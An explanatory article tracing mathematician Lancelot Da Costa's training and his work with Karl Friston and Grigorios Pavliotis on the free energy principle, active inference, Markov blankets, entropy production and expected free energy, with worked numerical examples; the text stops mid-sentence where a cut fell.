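# Lancelot Da Costa: from mathematics at Imperial College London to VERSES

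## How did Lancelot Da Costa come from pure mathematics to a theory of the brain?

Lancelot Da Costa is a mathematician who works on the free energy principle and active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that describes perception, learning and action as the reduction of a single quantity. Da Costa has mostly contributed mathematics: explicit assumptions, proofs, and methods that also apply to artificial agents. He earned his doctorate at Imperial College London, then did research at the company VERSES and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German AI research institute.

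### Training and supervisors

Da Costa earned a bachelor's in mathematics at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and the University of Toronto. He then earned a master's in pure mathematics at Cambridge, with Oscar Randal-Williams, and a research master's in brain sciences at University College London (UCL), with Friston and Biswa Sengupta, who worked in both neuroimaging and machine learning. This order comes from the podcast MLST, which interviewed him when he was a doctoral student. He had finished all three degrees by 1 October 2019, when his doctoral grant began.

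In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) recalls that by the time he finished Part III of the Mathematical Tripos, Cambridge's one-year master's course, he already wanted a fundamental theory of brain function that would also be useful for artificial intelligence. A friend then told him about the free energy principle, which he did not understand but found exciting. He attributes that excitement to his idealism as a pure mathematician. He entered neuroscience through the year at UCL. In his entry in *Current Students*, from the Mathematics of Random Systems CDT (the doctoral training centre, run by Imperial and Oxford, that he later joined), he wrote that he had hoped neuroscience would help him understand intelligent systems like the human brain.

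At UCL he worked with Friston on models of neural dynamics and became more critical of the principle. Da Costa writes that it was "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous foundations, although a decade of attempts led by Friston had made considerable progress. He saw an opening for a mathematician, so he arranged for Friston and Imperial's Grigorios Pavliotis to supervise his doctorate jointly.

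Friston trained in psychiatry and became known for methods of analysing brain scans. His statistical parametric mapping tests whether the signal in each small volume of a scan follows the experimental condition. Researchers now use it universally, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Karl Friston FMedSci FRS*. He became a professor at UCL in 1998 and scientific director of its Wellcome neuroimaging centre in 2001, according to Academia Europaea's *Karl Friston*. He was later also chief science officer of VERSES. In June 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it had accepted his resignation and would stop its AI research.

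Da Costa gave that centre, now the Wellcome Centre for Human Neuroimaging, as his second affiliation, alongside Imperial's mathematics department. The centre studies how the human brain generates behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and how to use that knowledge to help patients with neurological and psychiatric disorders. It brings together UCL's Functional Imaging Laboratory and a centre for computational psychiatry and ageing research shared with the Max Planck Society.

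Pavliotis, Professor of Applied Mathematics at Imperial, came to the problem from mathematics. Imperial College London's *Professor Greg Pavliotis* lists stochastic differential equations (equations for motion that is partly random) and nonequilibrium statistical mechanics among his main interests. The latter is the physics of systems, including all living things, that need a steady supply of energy to keep from running down. Pavliotis had joined the faculty in 2004, according to a welcome from MATH+, a Berlin mathematics centre that hosted him. He had also written a textbook on stochastic processes.

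Da Costa's path was less direct than it sounds in hindsight. In *Active Optimisation*, the abstract he submitted to Luxembourg's national research fund in 2019, he proposed an algorithm for Bayesian optimisation, which finds the best setting of something slow or expensive to test by keeping a probability model of the untested settings and using it to choose the next test. He wanted to make that choice with the score active inference uses for actions, and to prove that this worked better than the standard rules. His 2023 thesis contains none of this. Its three main chapters are mathematical physics, and he says that he left out practically all the applications to artificial intelligence. The 2019 plan already included the joint supervision, so the two accounts don't contradict each other, but his focus on foundations probably grew stronger during the doctorate. He also thanks the training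 centre's directors for taking a chance on him despite his "atypical academic background".

### The ideas he took up

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden states of the world produce observations. For example, when someone wakes up and sees a wet pavement, the hidden state is whether it rained in the night. The model has a prior, say one half for rain and one half for no rain, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of a wet pavement as 0.9 if it rained and 0.2 if it did not (somebody may have washed the street). Bayes' rule weighs 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 against 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the posterior probability of rain is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

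With two states this is a sum one can do in one's head. In a large model it is usually intractable, because the 0.55 becomes a sum over every combination of hidden states. Variational inference, a standard method in statistics and machine learning, replaces the sum with a search. One starts from some candidate belief q(s) about the hidden states s and adjusts it to lower the variational free energy, which for an observation o is

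$$F = \mathrm{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)] - \ln p(o).$$

"Belief" here means a probability distribution and does not imply consciousness. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the discrepancy between two distributions and is zero only when they match. The other term, −ln p(o), is the surprise of the observation under the model, which is larger for less probable observations. Since this term does not depend on q, changing q can lower F only by bringing q closer to the exact posterior. Because KL is never negative, F is always at least as large as the surprise.

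For the wet pavement, p(o) is 0.55, so the surprise is about 0.60 nats (units based on natural logarithms). For someone who keeps the prior belief, the discrepancy adds 0.26, so F is about 0.86. As the belief in rain rises from 0.50 to 0.82, the discrepancy falls to zero and F falls to 0.60, the lowest value any belief can give for this observation.

There is an apparent circle in this, because the formula contains the posterior that one is trying to find. Rearranging gets rid of it:

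$$F = \mathrm{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)] - \mathrm{E}_q[\ln p(o\mid s)],$$

where E_q is the average under the belief q. Everything here is known in advance. The first term, complexity, counts how far the belief has moved from the prior; the second subtracts its accuracy, that is, how well it accounts for the observation. In the example complexity rises from 0 to 0.22 while the accuracy part of F falls from 0.86 to 0.38, so the move is worth making.

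Active inference adds a second way to reduce free energy. The remaining 0.60 nats depend on what the agent observes, and it can act to observe something else. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) explains that free energy falls both when beliefs change to fit the sensory data and when action changes the data to fit the model. An agent whose generative model makes warmth probable will therefore move towards the fire. Plans are harder to evaluate because their observations do not exist yet, so the theory scores them with a related quantity, expected free energy, which also gives weight to what the agent would learn.

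So far this is a method for building or modelling an agent. The free energy principle is the much larger claim that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising variational free energy. A cell can fit this description without calculating anything. Parr and colleagues apply the claim to everything from organelles and cells to whole societies, and this breadth is much of why people dispute it. Even Maxwell Ramstead, who has written several papers with Da Costa, called the principle "quite polarizing" in the abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), and granted that in some respects it has yet to live up to the hype.

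Anyone who wants to prove such a claim needs a precise notion of "system" and of "distinct". For the first, Da Costa begins with a stochastic differential equation,

$$\dot{x}_t = f(x_t) + w_t.$$

Here x is the state of everything under study, f is the drift, the deterministic part of the motion, and w is the noise. For a marble in a jostled bowl, the drift pulls the marble towards the bottom and the noise knocks it about. After a while, the probability of finding the marble in any given place stops changing. He starts with equations of this kind because a theory of the brain has to be consistent with the rest of physics, and they already underlie statistical mechanics, with classical mechanics as the limit in which the noise on large bodies becomes negligible.

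The second notion is the Markov blanket. It applies when x is split into internal states μ, external states η and boundary states b between them. The boundary is a Markov blanket if μ and η are statistically independent once b is known, written μ ⊥ η | b. For a cell, the natural candidate is its surface. Inside and outside may still be strongly correlated, as long as the correlation runs through the boundary. This correlation allows internal states to carry information about what lies outside. In his thesis, Da Costa examines when they do so in the manner of Bayesian beliefs.

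### Neurons as free energy minimisers

His first paper with Friston and Sengupta was a preprint on a more concrete subject, *Neural dynamics under active inference* (2020). Da Costa, Parr and colleagues assumed that brains infer hidden states by minimising F, and asked whether the neural activity this implies is biologically plausible and efficient. Thomas Parr, the second author, was a colleague of Friston's at UCL. The paper probably grew out of Da Costa's master's year, when he studied a similar subject.

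Active inference prescribes a pair of equations for the case where the world has a finite number of possible states:

$$\dot{v} = -\nabla F, \qquad \mathbf{s} = \sigma(v).$$

The vector **s** holds one probability per hidden state. The vector v holds unrestricted numbers, which change in the direction that lowers F. The softmax function σ turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by their sum. The authors interpret v as the average voltage of populations of neurons and **s** as their firing rates. Established models of neural populations link average voltage to average firing rate by an S-shaped curve, and softmax extends that curve to several competing populations. In the wet-pavement example, with the authors' simulation step size of 0.25, the belief in rain rises from 0.50 to 0.59 after one step and to 0.81 after ten. The voltage changes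 shrink as the belief settles, and simulated traces of this kind resemble the field potentials that physiologists record.

The resemblance is in form. In the version of *Neural Dynamics under Active Inference* published in *Entropy*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2021) did not compare any simulated traces with recordings, and they say plainly that this still needs to be done. The comparison would not be simple, because one must first work out which generative model the animal is using.

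The efficiency argument rests on a way of measuring how far a belief travels. A change of information produces heat, as the physicist Rolf Landauer observed, so a brain that takes a roundabout path to its conclusion should waste energy. The right measure of the path is its information length. For two states, a small change dp in a probability p has length dp/√(p(1 − p)), which makes the move from 0.89 to 0.99 more than twice as long as the move from 0.50 to 0.60. An algorithm called natural gradient descent goes downhill as steeply as possible by this measure. Side by side, the two update rules are, up to normalisation,

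$$\mathbf{s}\,e^{-\epsilon\nabla F} \ \text{(active inference)}, \qquad \mathbf{s}\,(1-\epsilon\nabla F) \ \text{(natural gradient)},$$

with ε the step size. For small x, e^(−x) is close to 1 − x, so each step is nearly the same.

Small differences could still add up along a path, so the authors simulated two tasks. In one, a rat in a T-shaped maze looks for a reward in one of two arms and can first visit a cue that reveals which arm holds it. In the other, an agent has to guess the next item in a sequence whose rule it does not know. This second task has 144 hidden states, compared with eight in the maze. The authors ran 128 agents of each kind through 24 trials, changing only the rule for perceptual inference. Active inference took slightly shorter paths in the maze (a mean length of 2.71 against 2.78) and slightly longer ones in rule learning (14.36 against 13.86). The gap averaged less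 than 4% in both tasks.

The simulations support the claim that active inference is about as economical as natural gradient descent. They did not measure energy, and in a minority of trials both methods took much longer paths than the shortest one available, since neither method has the minimum's location in advance. Da Costa and colleagues also rely on F being convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum, so that going downhill always ends in the right place. The preprint's appendix has a gap on this point. It treats products of beliefs about successive moments as convex because the coefficients are positive, but a product such as xy is not convex. The conclusion still holds for the belief about one moment with the others held fixed, which covers the wet pavement example, but for a whole sequence of moments F can have more than one minimum.

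In the peer-review record for Da Costa and colleagues' paper, one reviewer called the manuscript excellent from a theoretical point of view but found the simulation support limited, and asked for a more complex free energy surface. Another could not tell what the main contribution was, since the algorithm looked relatively standard. Da Costa and his colleagues resubmitted the paper with the same two tasks but a fuller account of the experiments and clearer figures, and all three reviewers of that version were satisfied. The paper appeared in April 2021, when Da Costa was in the second year of his doctorate.

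## What did his doctorate at Imperial College London establish?

Da Costa's thesis, dated October 2023, is built from three of the 32 published or under-review papers he lists from his doctorate. The paper on neural dynamics is not one of the three. Luxembourg's national research fund paid for the research, and he credits the grant with giving him "unparalleled intellectual freedom".

He lists four awards for the work. In 2022 the American Physical Society gave him a Distinguished Student Award at its March meeting in Chicago, and the quantitative finance company G-Research gave him an Excellence Grant. In 2023 he received a best paper award from the journal *Entropy* and Imperial's Doris Chen Award.

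All three papers start from the stochastic differential equation ẋ = f(x) + w, with increasingly strong assumptions about the system. For entropy production, Da Costa mainly assumes a steady state, in which the probability of each state stays constant over time. For Bayesian mechanics he adds a Markov blanket, and for the free energy principle he also restricts which states may influence which others.

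### Entropy production

Nobody can tell whether a film of the marble in its jostled bowl is playing forwards or backwards. Stirring makes the direction detectable, because the marble then tends to circle one way. The entropy production rate, e_p, measures the statistical difference between the two films as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of forward and backward paths, per unit of time. Physically, it is the minimum energy per unit of time needed to keep a system in a steady state away from equilibrium, so biophysicists use it to estimate how much metabolic energy molecular motors use.

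To calculate it, Da Costa and Pavliotis (2022), in *The entropy production of stationary diffusions*, split the drift into two parts, f = f_rev + f_irr. The reversible part pulls the system towards its more probable states, against the noise. The irreversible part makes it circulate without changing how probable each state is, and it alone changes sign when time runs backwards. The entropy production rate is then

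$$e_p = \mathrm{E}\left[f_{\mathrm{irr}}^{\top} D^{-} f_{\mathrm{irr}}\right],$$

where the average is over the steady state and D is half the covariance of the noise. D⁻ is the pseudo-inverse of D, which inverts it only in the directions the noise reaches.

Suppose a marble on a plane has drift −(I + wJ)x and D = I, where J rotates by 90 degrees and w is the speed of stirring. The pull towards the centre is −x and the circulation is −wJx. The steady state is a standard Gaussian for every w, so still photographs of the marble would reveal nothing about the stirring. Rotation preserves length, so the squared circulation is w²|x|². The average of |x|² is 2, one for each coordinate, so e_p = 2w². Someone watching the film therefore gains on average 2 nats of evidence per unit of time about which way it is running when w = 1, and 18 nats when w = 3.

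Mathematicians already knew this formula for noise that acts in every direction. Da Costa and Pavliotis extended it to noise that acts only in some directions. If the circulation stays within those directions, the formula holds under mild technical conditions. If it leaves them with positive probability, e_p is infinite, because the forward process can take paths that the backward process cannot.

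Underdamped Langevin dynamics, a standard model of a particle in a warm fluid, has infinite entropy production under Da Costa and Pavliotis's definition of time reversal. Friction and random kicks act on the particle's momentum, and its position follows the momentum. When the motion is played backward, the position moves against the momentum, so a single instant is enough to tell which way time is running. This result depends on a convention, because physicists usually flip the momentum when they reverse time. With the flip, the forward and backward motions are statistically identical and the entropy production is zero. Da Costa and Pavliotis say that their values have a physical meaning only where their definition of time reversal does.

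The thesis presents the extension as important for biology, where noise usually has some memory. The theorem applies if one models such noise by adding variables that carry the memory and letting white noise, which has none, act only on those. With noise of constant strength, however, the usual measure of irreversibility is normally infinite, as in the Langevin case, because the original variables move without any direct noise. The theorem therefore shows when the measure breaks down, but it doesn't give biologists a finite number for these systems. It is more immediately useful for checking simulations, since a numerical scheme can change how irreversible a process is.

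### Bayesian mechanics

When a steady state has a Markov blanket, one can ask more specifically when the inside of the system carries beliefs about the outside. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) answers this question for Gaussian steady states. Da Costa wrote the first draft, and his other co-authors were Pavliotis and Conor Heins, a researcher on collective behaviour at the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior.

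For each boundary state b there is an average internal state and an average external state. The authors look for a function S, the synchronisation map, that turns one into the other:

$$S(\mathrm{E}[\mu\mid b]) = \mathrm{E}[\eta\mid b]\quad\text{for every } b.$$

A map from average internal states to average external states exists exactly when any two boundary states with the same average internal state also have the same average external state. In vision, for instance, many patterns of light on the retina can produce the same average activity in the visual cortex. The map exists only if those patterns also point to the same scene, since otherwise the activity doesn't determine the scene. If the internal state has at least as many dimensions as the boundary state, and the couplings between them are drawn at random, the condition holds with probability one.

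With one variable of each kind, one can check this by hand. The authors use a Gaussian whose precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance, is

$$\Pi=\begin{bmatrix}2&1&0\\1&2&1\\0&1&2\end{bmatrix},$$

in the order external, boundary, internal. The zero between external and internal is the Markov blanket. Here both averages are −b/2, so S leaves its input unchanged. If b = 2, the average internal state is −1, and so is the average external state. Now set the entry linking boundary and internal state to zero. The average internal state becomes 0 for every b, while the average external state is still −b/2. No function can turn 0 into all of those values.

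The thesis illustrates the same contrast with a simulation. Da Costa drew a million samples from a Gaussian with a Markov blanket, grouped them by boundary state, and averaged the internal states and the external states separately within each group. When the condition held, the map predicted the external averages from the internal ones. When the condition failed, the internal states represented the external states only in a degenerate way.

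Given the map, the authors assign each internal state a Gaussian belief centred on S(μ), whose variance they define to be that of the exact posterior. The average internal state then encodes the exact posterior and minimises variational free energy, but the internal state at a given moment may not. In the example above, the internal state at b = 2 scatters around −1 with a variance of one half, so it may be −0.3 and encode a belief centred on the wrong value.

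If the boundary is split into sensory states, such as receptors, and active states, such as muscles, the average active state also minimises free energy. Under further assumptions, it behaves like a PID controller, a common engineering device that corrects a signal using its current error, accumulated past error and rate of change. Da Costa and colleagues found this in the mathematics and in simple simulations. Testing it on an organism would require recording the organism's inside, boundary and surroundings at the same time, which they call an outstanding challenge.

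### The dispute over Markov blankets

All this assumes a Markov blanket. Earlier work on the free energy principle had suggested that one appears whenever the inside and outside of a system influence each other only through a boundary. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested this on weakly coupled linear systems, where exact calculation is possible. They found that the principle's requirements hold only in a very narrow range of parameters, within which perception and action must mirror each other in a way highly unusual for living things. They argued that the requirements are unlikely to hold more widely in complicated systems if they hold so rarely in simple ones.

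A one-way chain shows how a blanket can fail. Let an external state η drive a sensory state s, which drives an internal state μ:

$$\dot\eta=-\eta+w_1,\qquad \dot s=-s+\eta+w_2,\qquad \dot\mu=-\mu+s+w_3,$$

with D = I again. Nothing passes directly between η and μ. Yet once s is known, they still have a correlation of about −0.04. The internal state depends on past values of s, and those carry information about η that the present value of s lacks. The correlation is small, but a Markov blanket requires zero. The converse fails as well: Da Costa and colleagues give an example with exactly the precision matrix above in which the internal and external states push each other directly. Who influences whom and what is statistically independent of what are separate matters.

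Aguilera and colleagues also objected to the role of averages. The average motion for a given boundary state leaves out the system's history, which helps determine what it does next. They compared this with saying that organisms maximise fitness on average, which reveals little about what one organism will do.

The critics were not outsiders. Beren Millidge and Christopher Buckley, two of the four, appear among the colleagues Da Costa thanks in his thesis, and Millidge has written papers with him. The reply, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* by Heins and Da Costa (2022), accepts that a boundary in the pattern of influences does not guarantee a Markov blanket, and works out when it does. They assume that the circulating part of the drift does not couple internal and active states with external and sensory ones. The one-way chain violates this assumption. Where it holds, a linear system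 with no direct influence between inside and outside has a Markov blanket exactly when

$$Q_{\eta s}H_{s\mu}=0.$$

Q describes the circulation and H is the precision matrix. When the states are single variables, either no circulation links the external and sensory states, or the sensory and internal states are conditionally independent.

Heins and Da Costa leave open whether that is rare, because the answer depends on which systems one counts. They offer a reason for optimism: if each part of a large system interacts only with its neighbours, both matrices consist mostly of zeros, and their products will probably vanish. That seems plausible for cells in a tissue or birds in a flock, but it is an assumption about real systems, and they leave checking it to future work. In their reply, they therefore give up the general claim and defend a narrower one, though nobody had established how widely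 it applied.

Heins and Da Costa also discuss the sparse coupling conjecture. In their version, two states are conditionally independent, given all the others, whenever at least one of them does not directly influence the other. This is false for the one-way chain, where η drives s and the two are correlated. Supporters of the conjecture propose it for a "generic" class of systems, which the thesis describes as sufficiently high-dimensional and nonlinear. Heins and Da Costa prove it for the linear systems that satisfy their conditions, but it remains unproven in general. They point out possible counterexamples among nonlinear systems, in which the circulation between two states depends on a distant third.

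### From states to paths

Another possible solution is to define the blanket over paths instead of states. Sakthivadivel (2022), who has written other papers with Da Costa and Friston, agreed in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* that the version based on states is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectured that a version based on paths would restore the principle's explanatory power. Da Costa goes further in his thesis, calling a blanket over paths "the proper way" to define a boundary, and says this became clear after the 2021 paper.

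The third thesis paper, *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022), makes this change. In its model, external states influence sensory states but not internal or active ones, and internal states influence active states but not sensory or external ones. The noise on each group is independent. These assumptions are enough to prove that internal and external paths are independent once the boundary's path and the starting state are known.

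The proof is short. A path is improbable to the extent that it needs unlikely noise, and the noise it needs at each moment is ẋ − f. For independent noises this gives

$$-\ln p(\text{path}) = \sum_i \int \frac{(\dot x_i - f_i)^2}{4D_i}\,dt + \dots,$$

where the omitted terms separate in the same way. No f depends on both internal and external states, so no term contains both. The sum splits into one part for the outside and the boundary and another for the inside and the boundary, which is conditional independence. In the one-way chain, the whole path of s contains the past values that the present value lacked, so the blanket that failed for states holds for paths.

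This answers the complaint that blankets are rare, provided the influences have this pattern. To show that the inside also performs inference, Friston and colleagues return to the steady state and use its probabilities as the generative model, which brings back the restrictions on circulation. They then show that the most likely path of the internal and active states follows the slope of variational free energy. An individual system follows this path exactly only if the noise on its own states is negligible. Friston and colleagues call such systems precise particles and suggest that organisms come close, because averaging over thousands of neurons removes most of the noise. They then derive expected free energy for precise particles.

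They acknowledge that much of this is definition, calling the principle "(almost) tautological". They say that it cannot be falsified as a mathematical statement, although a specific generative model can be. In their derivation, they stipulate that the internal states encode the exact posterior, so free energy equals surprise. The labels "inside" and "outside" are also interchangeable, so one could say that the environment infers the state of the organism. They ask whether talk of inference here is "just teleological window-dressing", and answer with a second derivation that works directly with paths and requires a different kind of noise.

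### Noise with a memory

Da Costa describes the reliance on white noise as perhaps the main limitation of his thesis. White noise at one moment is unrelated to white noise at the next. This is a reasonable assumption for a molecule bombarded by other molecules, but much less so for a neuron or an animal, where the fluctuations are the output of other systems and persist for a while.

The alternative uses generalised coordinates, which describe a system by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on, as if these were separate variables. They are the coefficients of a Taylor series:

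$$x(t) = x + x't + \tfrac{1}{2}x''t^2 + \dots$$

A marble with position 1, velocity 2 and acceleration −4 will be at about 1.18 after 0.1 units of time. A point in the larger space that includes velocity and acceleration therefore represents a short stretch of path, so a blanket over paths becomes a blanket over points. This is why Da Costa says the sparse coupling conjecture always holds for systems that can be expanded this way. The coordinates require noise smooth enough to differentiate, which rules out white noise.

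Friston and colleagues show that when the noise is smooth, the most likely internal path is the one that would be computed by generalised Bayesian filtering, an existing statistical method for estimating hidden states from a stream of data. This is a firmer link to inference than a stipulated belief. But they drop the higher derivatives of the drift, so the expansion is exact for linear systems and otherwise accurate only over short times. They say six orders of motion are usually enough in practice.

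Da Costa spent nearly all of his fourth year on the analysis, simulation and filtering of systems with this kind of noise, and planned to make the work a chapter of his thesis. He needed two more months, unpaid, and writes that Imperial's administration refused to extend the deadline. He submitted the thesis without the chapter and returned to the subject in a 2025 paper on generalised coordinates for stochastic differential equations.

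## What did he and Karl Friston's group show about how agents decide?

During his doctorate, Da Costa also worked on how an agent that follows active inference should choose what to do, a question his thesis mostly leaves out. He did most of this work with Friston's group at UCL. Of the 32 papers he lists in the thesis, Friston co-wrote at least 24, Thomas Parr 14, Noor Sajid 11, Conor Heins 9 and Pavliotis 5. One entry ends in "et al.", so the counts may be slightly higher.

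### A common scheme

By 2020, researchers had used active inference to simulate reading, addiction, navigation and much else. The method had grown with each application, and it was often hard to see how the equations they used related to the underlying principle. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) derived the whole method in one place, for worlds with a finite number of states, observations and actions.

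The agent's generative model is a partially observable Markov decision process. The next state of the world depends on the current state and the agent's action, and the agent sees only observations, which may give incomplete information about the state. A "policy" in this literature is a sequence of actions, such as "go down, then left". At each time step the agent does the following:

1. For every policy, it infers past, present and future states, using the voltage and firing-rate equations from Da Costa's first paper with Friston.
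2. It calculates the expected free energy G of every policy.
3. It gives each policy π the probability Q(π) = σ(−γG(π)). Here σ is the softmax function and γ, the precision, sets how much differences in G matter.
4. It adds up the probabilities of all the policies that prescribe the same next action, and takes the action with the highest total.

Learning is slower and amounts to counting. After each trial, the agent adds what it saw to a running tally for each state it thinks it was in. If it starts with an imaginary count of one for each of two observations, seeing the first one three times raises that observation's estimated probability from 1/2 to 4/5. Da Costa and his co-authors present all this as a hypothesis about how brains might implement the principle, and link precision to the firing of dopamine neurons.

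Parr and Sajid both worked at the Wellcome Centre. Parr had written his doctoral thesis on active vision, and in 2022 he, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston published a textbook on active inference. Sajid had led a comparison of active inference with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to maximise reward. Heins worked with Da Costa mainly on Markov blankets. For their reply to Aguilera and colleagues, Heins did the formal analysis and wrote the first draft. He also led the work on pymdp, a Python library for simulating agents of the kind the synthesis describes.

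### Expected free energy

How the agent behaves depends mostly on G. When the agent's preferences are about outcomes, G is

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)]\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[\ln p(o)]}_{\text{expected log preference}},$$

with both averages over the observations the agent predicts under the policy. Information gain is how far an observation would move the agent's beliefs. The distribution p(o) is high for outcomes the agent prefers, however likely they really are, so a preference takes the form of an optimistic expectation.

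Suppose a ball is under one of two cups, with equal probability. The agent can lift the left cup or look at a blank wall. It has no preference among the things it might see, so if it maximised only reward, it would be indifferent between the two actions. Lifting the cup shows the agent where the ball is, which gains it ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information, while looking at the wall gains it none. G is therefore 0.69 lower for lifting the cup, and with precision 1 the softmax gives that action probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. With precision 4, the probability is 16/17.

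Log preference and information are measured in the same units, so the agent will also accept a less preferred outcome to gain information. It favours the cup as long as its preference for what it sees there is more than half its preference for the wall.

The reward maximiser is indifferent only because its reward doesn't depend on where the ball is. If there were a prize for pointing to the right cup on the next move, a reward maximiser that planned two moves ahead would look too. Expected free energy also assigns value to information that has no further use.

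The synthesis also has a version with preferences over hidden states:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}[q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,p(s)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{H}[p(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Risk is the gap between predicted and preferred states. Ambiguity is how unpredictable an observation would be even to someone who knew the state (H stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability). This version is sometimes larger than minus information gain minus log preference, and never smaller. A modeller's choice between the two versions can also change the agent's decision. If the agent prefers all states equally, lifting the cup and looking at the wall have the same risk. Neither has any ambiguity, because the state fixes what the agent sees. The two actions therefore tie, and the agent no longer favours lifting the cup out of curiosity.

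### Planning over future beliefs

A fixed sequence of actions cannot take account of what the agent will see on the way. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, replaced the list of sequences with a recursion:

$$G(a_t\mid o_t) = \underbrace{g(a_t\mid o_t)}_{\text{next step}} + \mathrm{E}\big[\underbrace{G(a_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1})}_{\text{later steps}}\big].$$

For each action, the agent imagines each observation that might follow, works out what it would then believe, scores what it would do next given that belief, and averages the results. The name "sophisticated" comes from economics, where a sophisticated player has beliefs about beliefs. Da Costa and his coauthors describe this as a move from asking what would happen to asking "what would I believe about what would happen if I did that". The agent therefore searches a tree of possible futures, which the simulations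 kept manageable by dropping any branch whose probability fell below 1/16.

The first simulations used the T-shaped maze again. The arm without the reward held a punishment, and the cue was right 95% of the time. The simulated rat made two moves in each of 32 trials. After the first couple of trials the reward was always on the left, so the rat could eventually stop consulting the cue. The sophisticated rat stopped at trial 16. A rat that looked only one move ahead was less confident but stopped sooner, at trial 10.

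The order reversed when Friston and his co-authors made the cue slightly unpleasant, giving it a value of −1 nat. A cue that is right 95% of the time gives about 0.49 nats of information, which doesn't make up for that, so the rat that looks one move ahead never left the centre. The sophisticated rat also counted the second move. Rewards and punishments were worth plus and minus 2, so following the cue would bring 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8 on average, enough to outweigh the unpleasantness. This rat kept visiting the cue until trial 12 and then went straight to the reward.

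This comparison shows the value of looking further ahead, but doesn't separate it from the value of planning over beliefs, because the sophisticated rat planned two moves ahead and the other only one. The same is true of a larger test, on an 8 × 8 grid with electric shocks in some squares. The rat got stuck behind a row of shocks near its goal when it planned three moves ahead, but took the shortest path, in eight moves, when it planned four ahead. It already knew where the shocks were and was minimising only expected cost.

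Another run on the same grid is better evidence for the information term. The rat had no goal and did not know where the shocks were. When it chose moves by expected free energy, it visited nearly every square in 64 moves. When it chose by expected cost alone, it moved once, returned to its starting square and stayed there.

Others have since extended the recursion to groups. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), an agent's expected free energy depends on what another agent might do and observe, as well as on its own actions and observations.

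### When it matches the best possible plan

An obvious test of a decision-making method is whether it earns as much reward as possible. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) worked out when active inference does. Da Costa wrote the proofs and the first draft, and *Neural Computation* published the paper in 2023. One co-author, Ryan Smith of the Laureate Institute for Brain Research in Tulsa, had fitted Bayesian models of this kind to patients with depression, anxiety, eating disorders and addiction.

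They used Bellman optimality as their standard. A rule for choosing actions is Bellman optimal if no other rule has a higher expected total reward, whatever the current state and time. Backward induction finds such a rule by solving the last decision first, for every possible state, and then working back to the present.

To compare the two, Da Costa and his co-authors turned rewards into preferences. A state with reward R(s) gets a preference proportional to exp(βR(s)), and β says how much the agent cares about reward. If the agent can see the state directly, then up to a constant

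$$G = -\beta\,\mathrm{E}[R] - \mathrm{H}[q(s)].$$

As β grows, the reward term in G increasingly outweighs the other term. A 0.69-nat advantage in that other term offsets 0.69 units of reward when β is 1, but only about 0.007 when β is 100. In the limit, the other term matters only when actions tie on reward, and it then favours those that keep more options open.

In that limit, the standard scheme is Bellman optimal for one step, but not beyond. For example, an agent might have to choose between two rooms, each with two doors. Room A has a prize of 1 behind one of its doors. Each door is equally likely to have the prize, but the agent will see which one does as soon as it enters. Room B has a prize of 0.6 behind both doors. The standard scheme scores fixed sequences of actions. "Room A, then left" and "room A, then right" are each worth 0.5 on average, while either sequence through room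 B is worth 0.6, so the agent goes to room B. The recursive scheme takes into account that the agent will pick the door with the prize once it has seen it, so room A is worth 1 and the agent goes there.

The recursive scheme, sophisticated inference, is Bellman optimal over any finite horizon, because in the limit it becomes backward induction. The same holds when the agent cannot see the state, as long as it infers the state exactly. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) give a general account of why such recursions work in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*. For the recursion to work, what happens next must depend on the past only through a summary the agent can update as it goes. When the state is hidden, the agent's belief about it is such a summary.

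The result holds only if the agent knows the rewards and how its actions change the world, which a reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn. Da Costa and his co-authors acknowledge that sophisticated inference as published does not generally infer states exactly, but they say it will "vastly outperform" the standard scheme on most reward tasks. That seems likely for tasks like the two rooms, but the theorems don't measure the gap.

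Planning this way also takes a lot of computation. With five actions, there are 625 sequences of length four and almost ten million of length ten, before counting the possible observations. Reinforcement learning that plans with a model has the same difficulty. In *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021), Da Costa, Théophile Champion and two colleagues developed a way to search the tree selectively. Others have used dynamic programming, which stores and reuses the scores of later steps.

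### A derivation from physics

So far the score itself has been taken for granted. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, set out to derive it from physics, in a paper first presented at a 2022 workshop. They make three assumptions:

- The agent and its environment evolve together as a random process, made up of external states s, observations o and actions a.
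- The agent is "precise", meaning that the full course of external events determines what it observes and does. The justification is that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics.
- The number of possible histories is countable. This is a technical condition that they expect to be able to remove.

They then interpret two probabilities. P(s, o | a, h), where h is the history so far and a is a future course of action, is what the agent predicts if it acts that way. P(s, o | h), which leaves the action open, is what the agent prefers. From this they prove that

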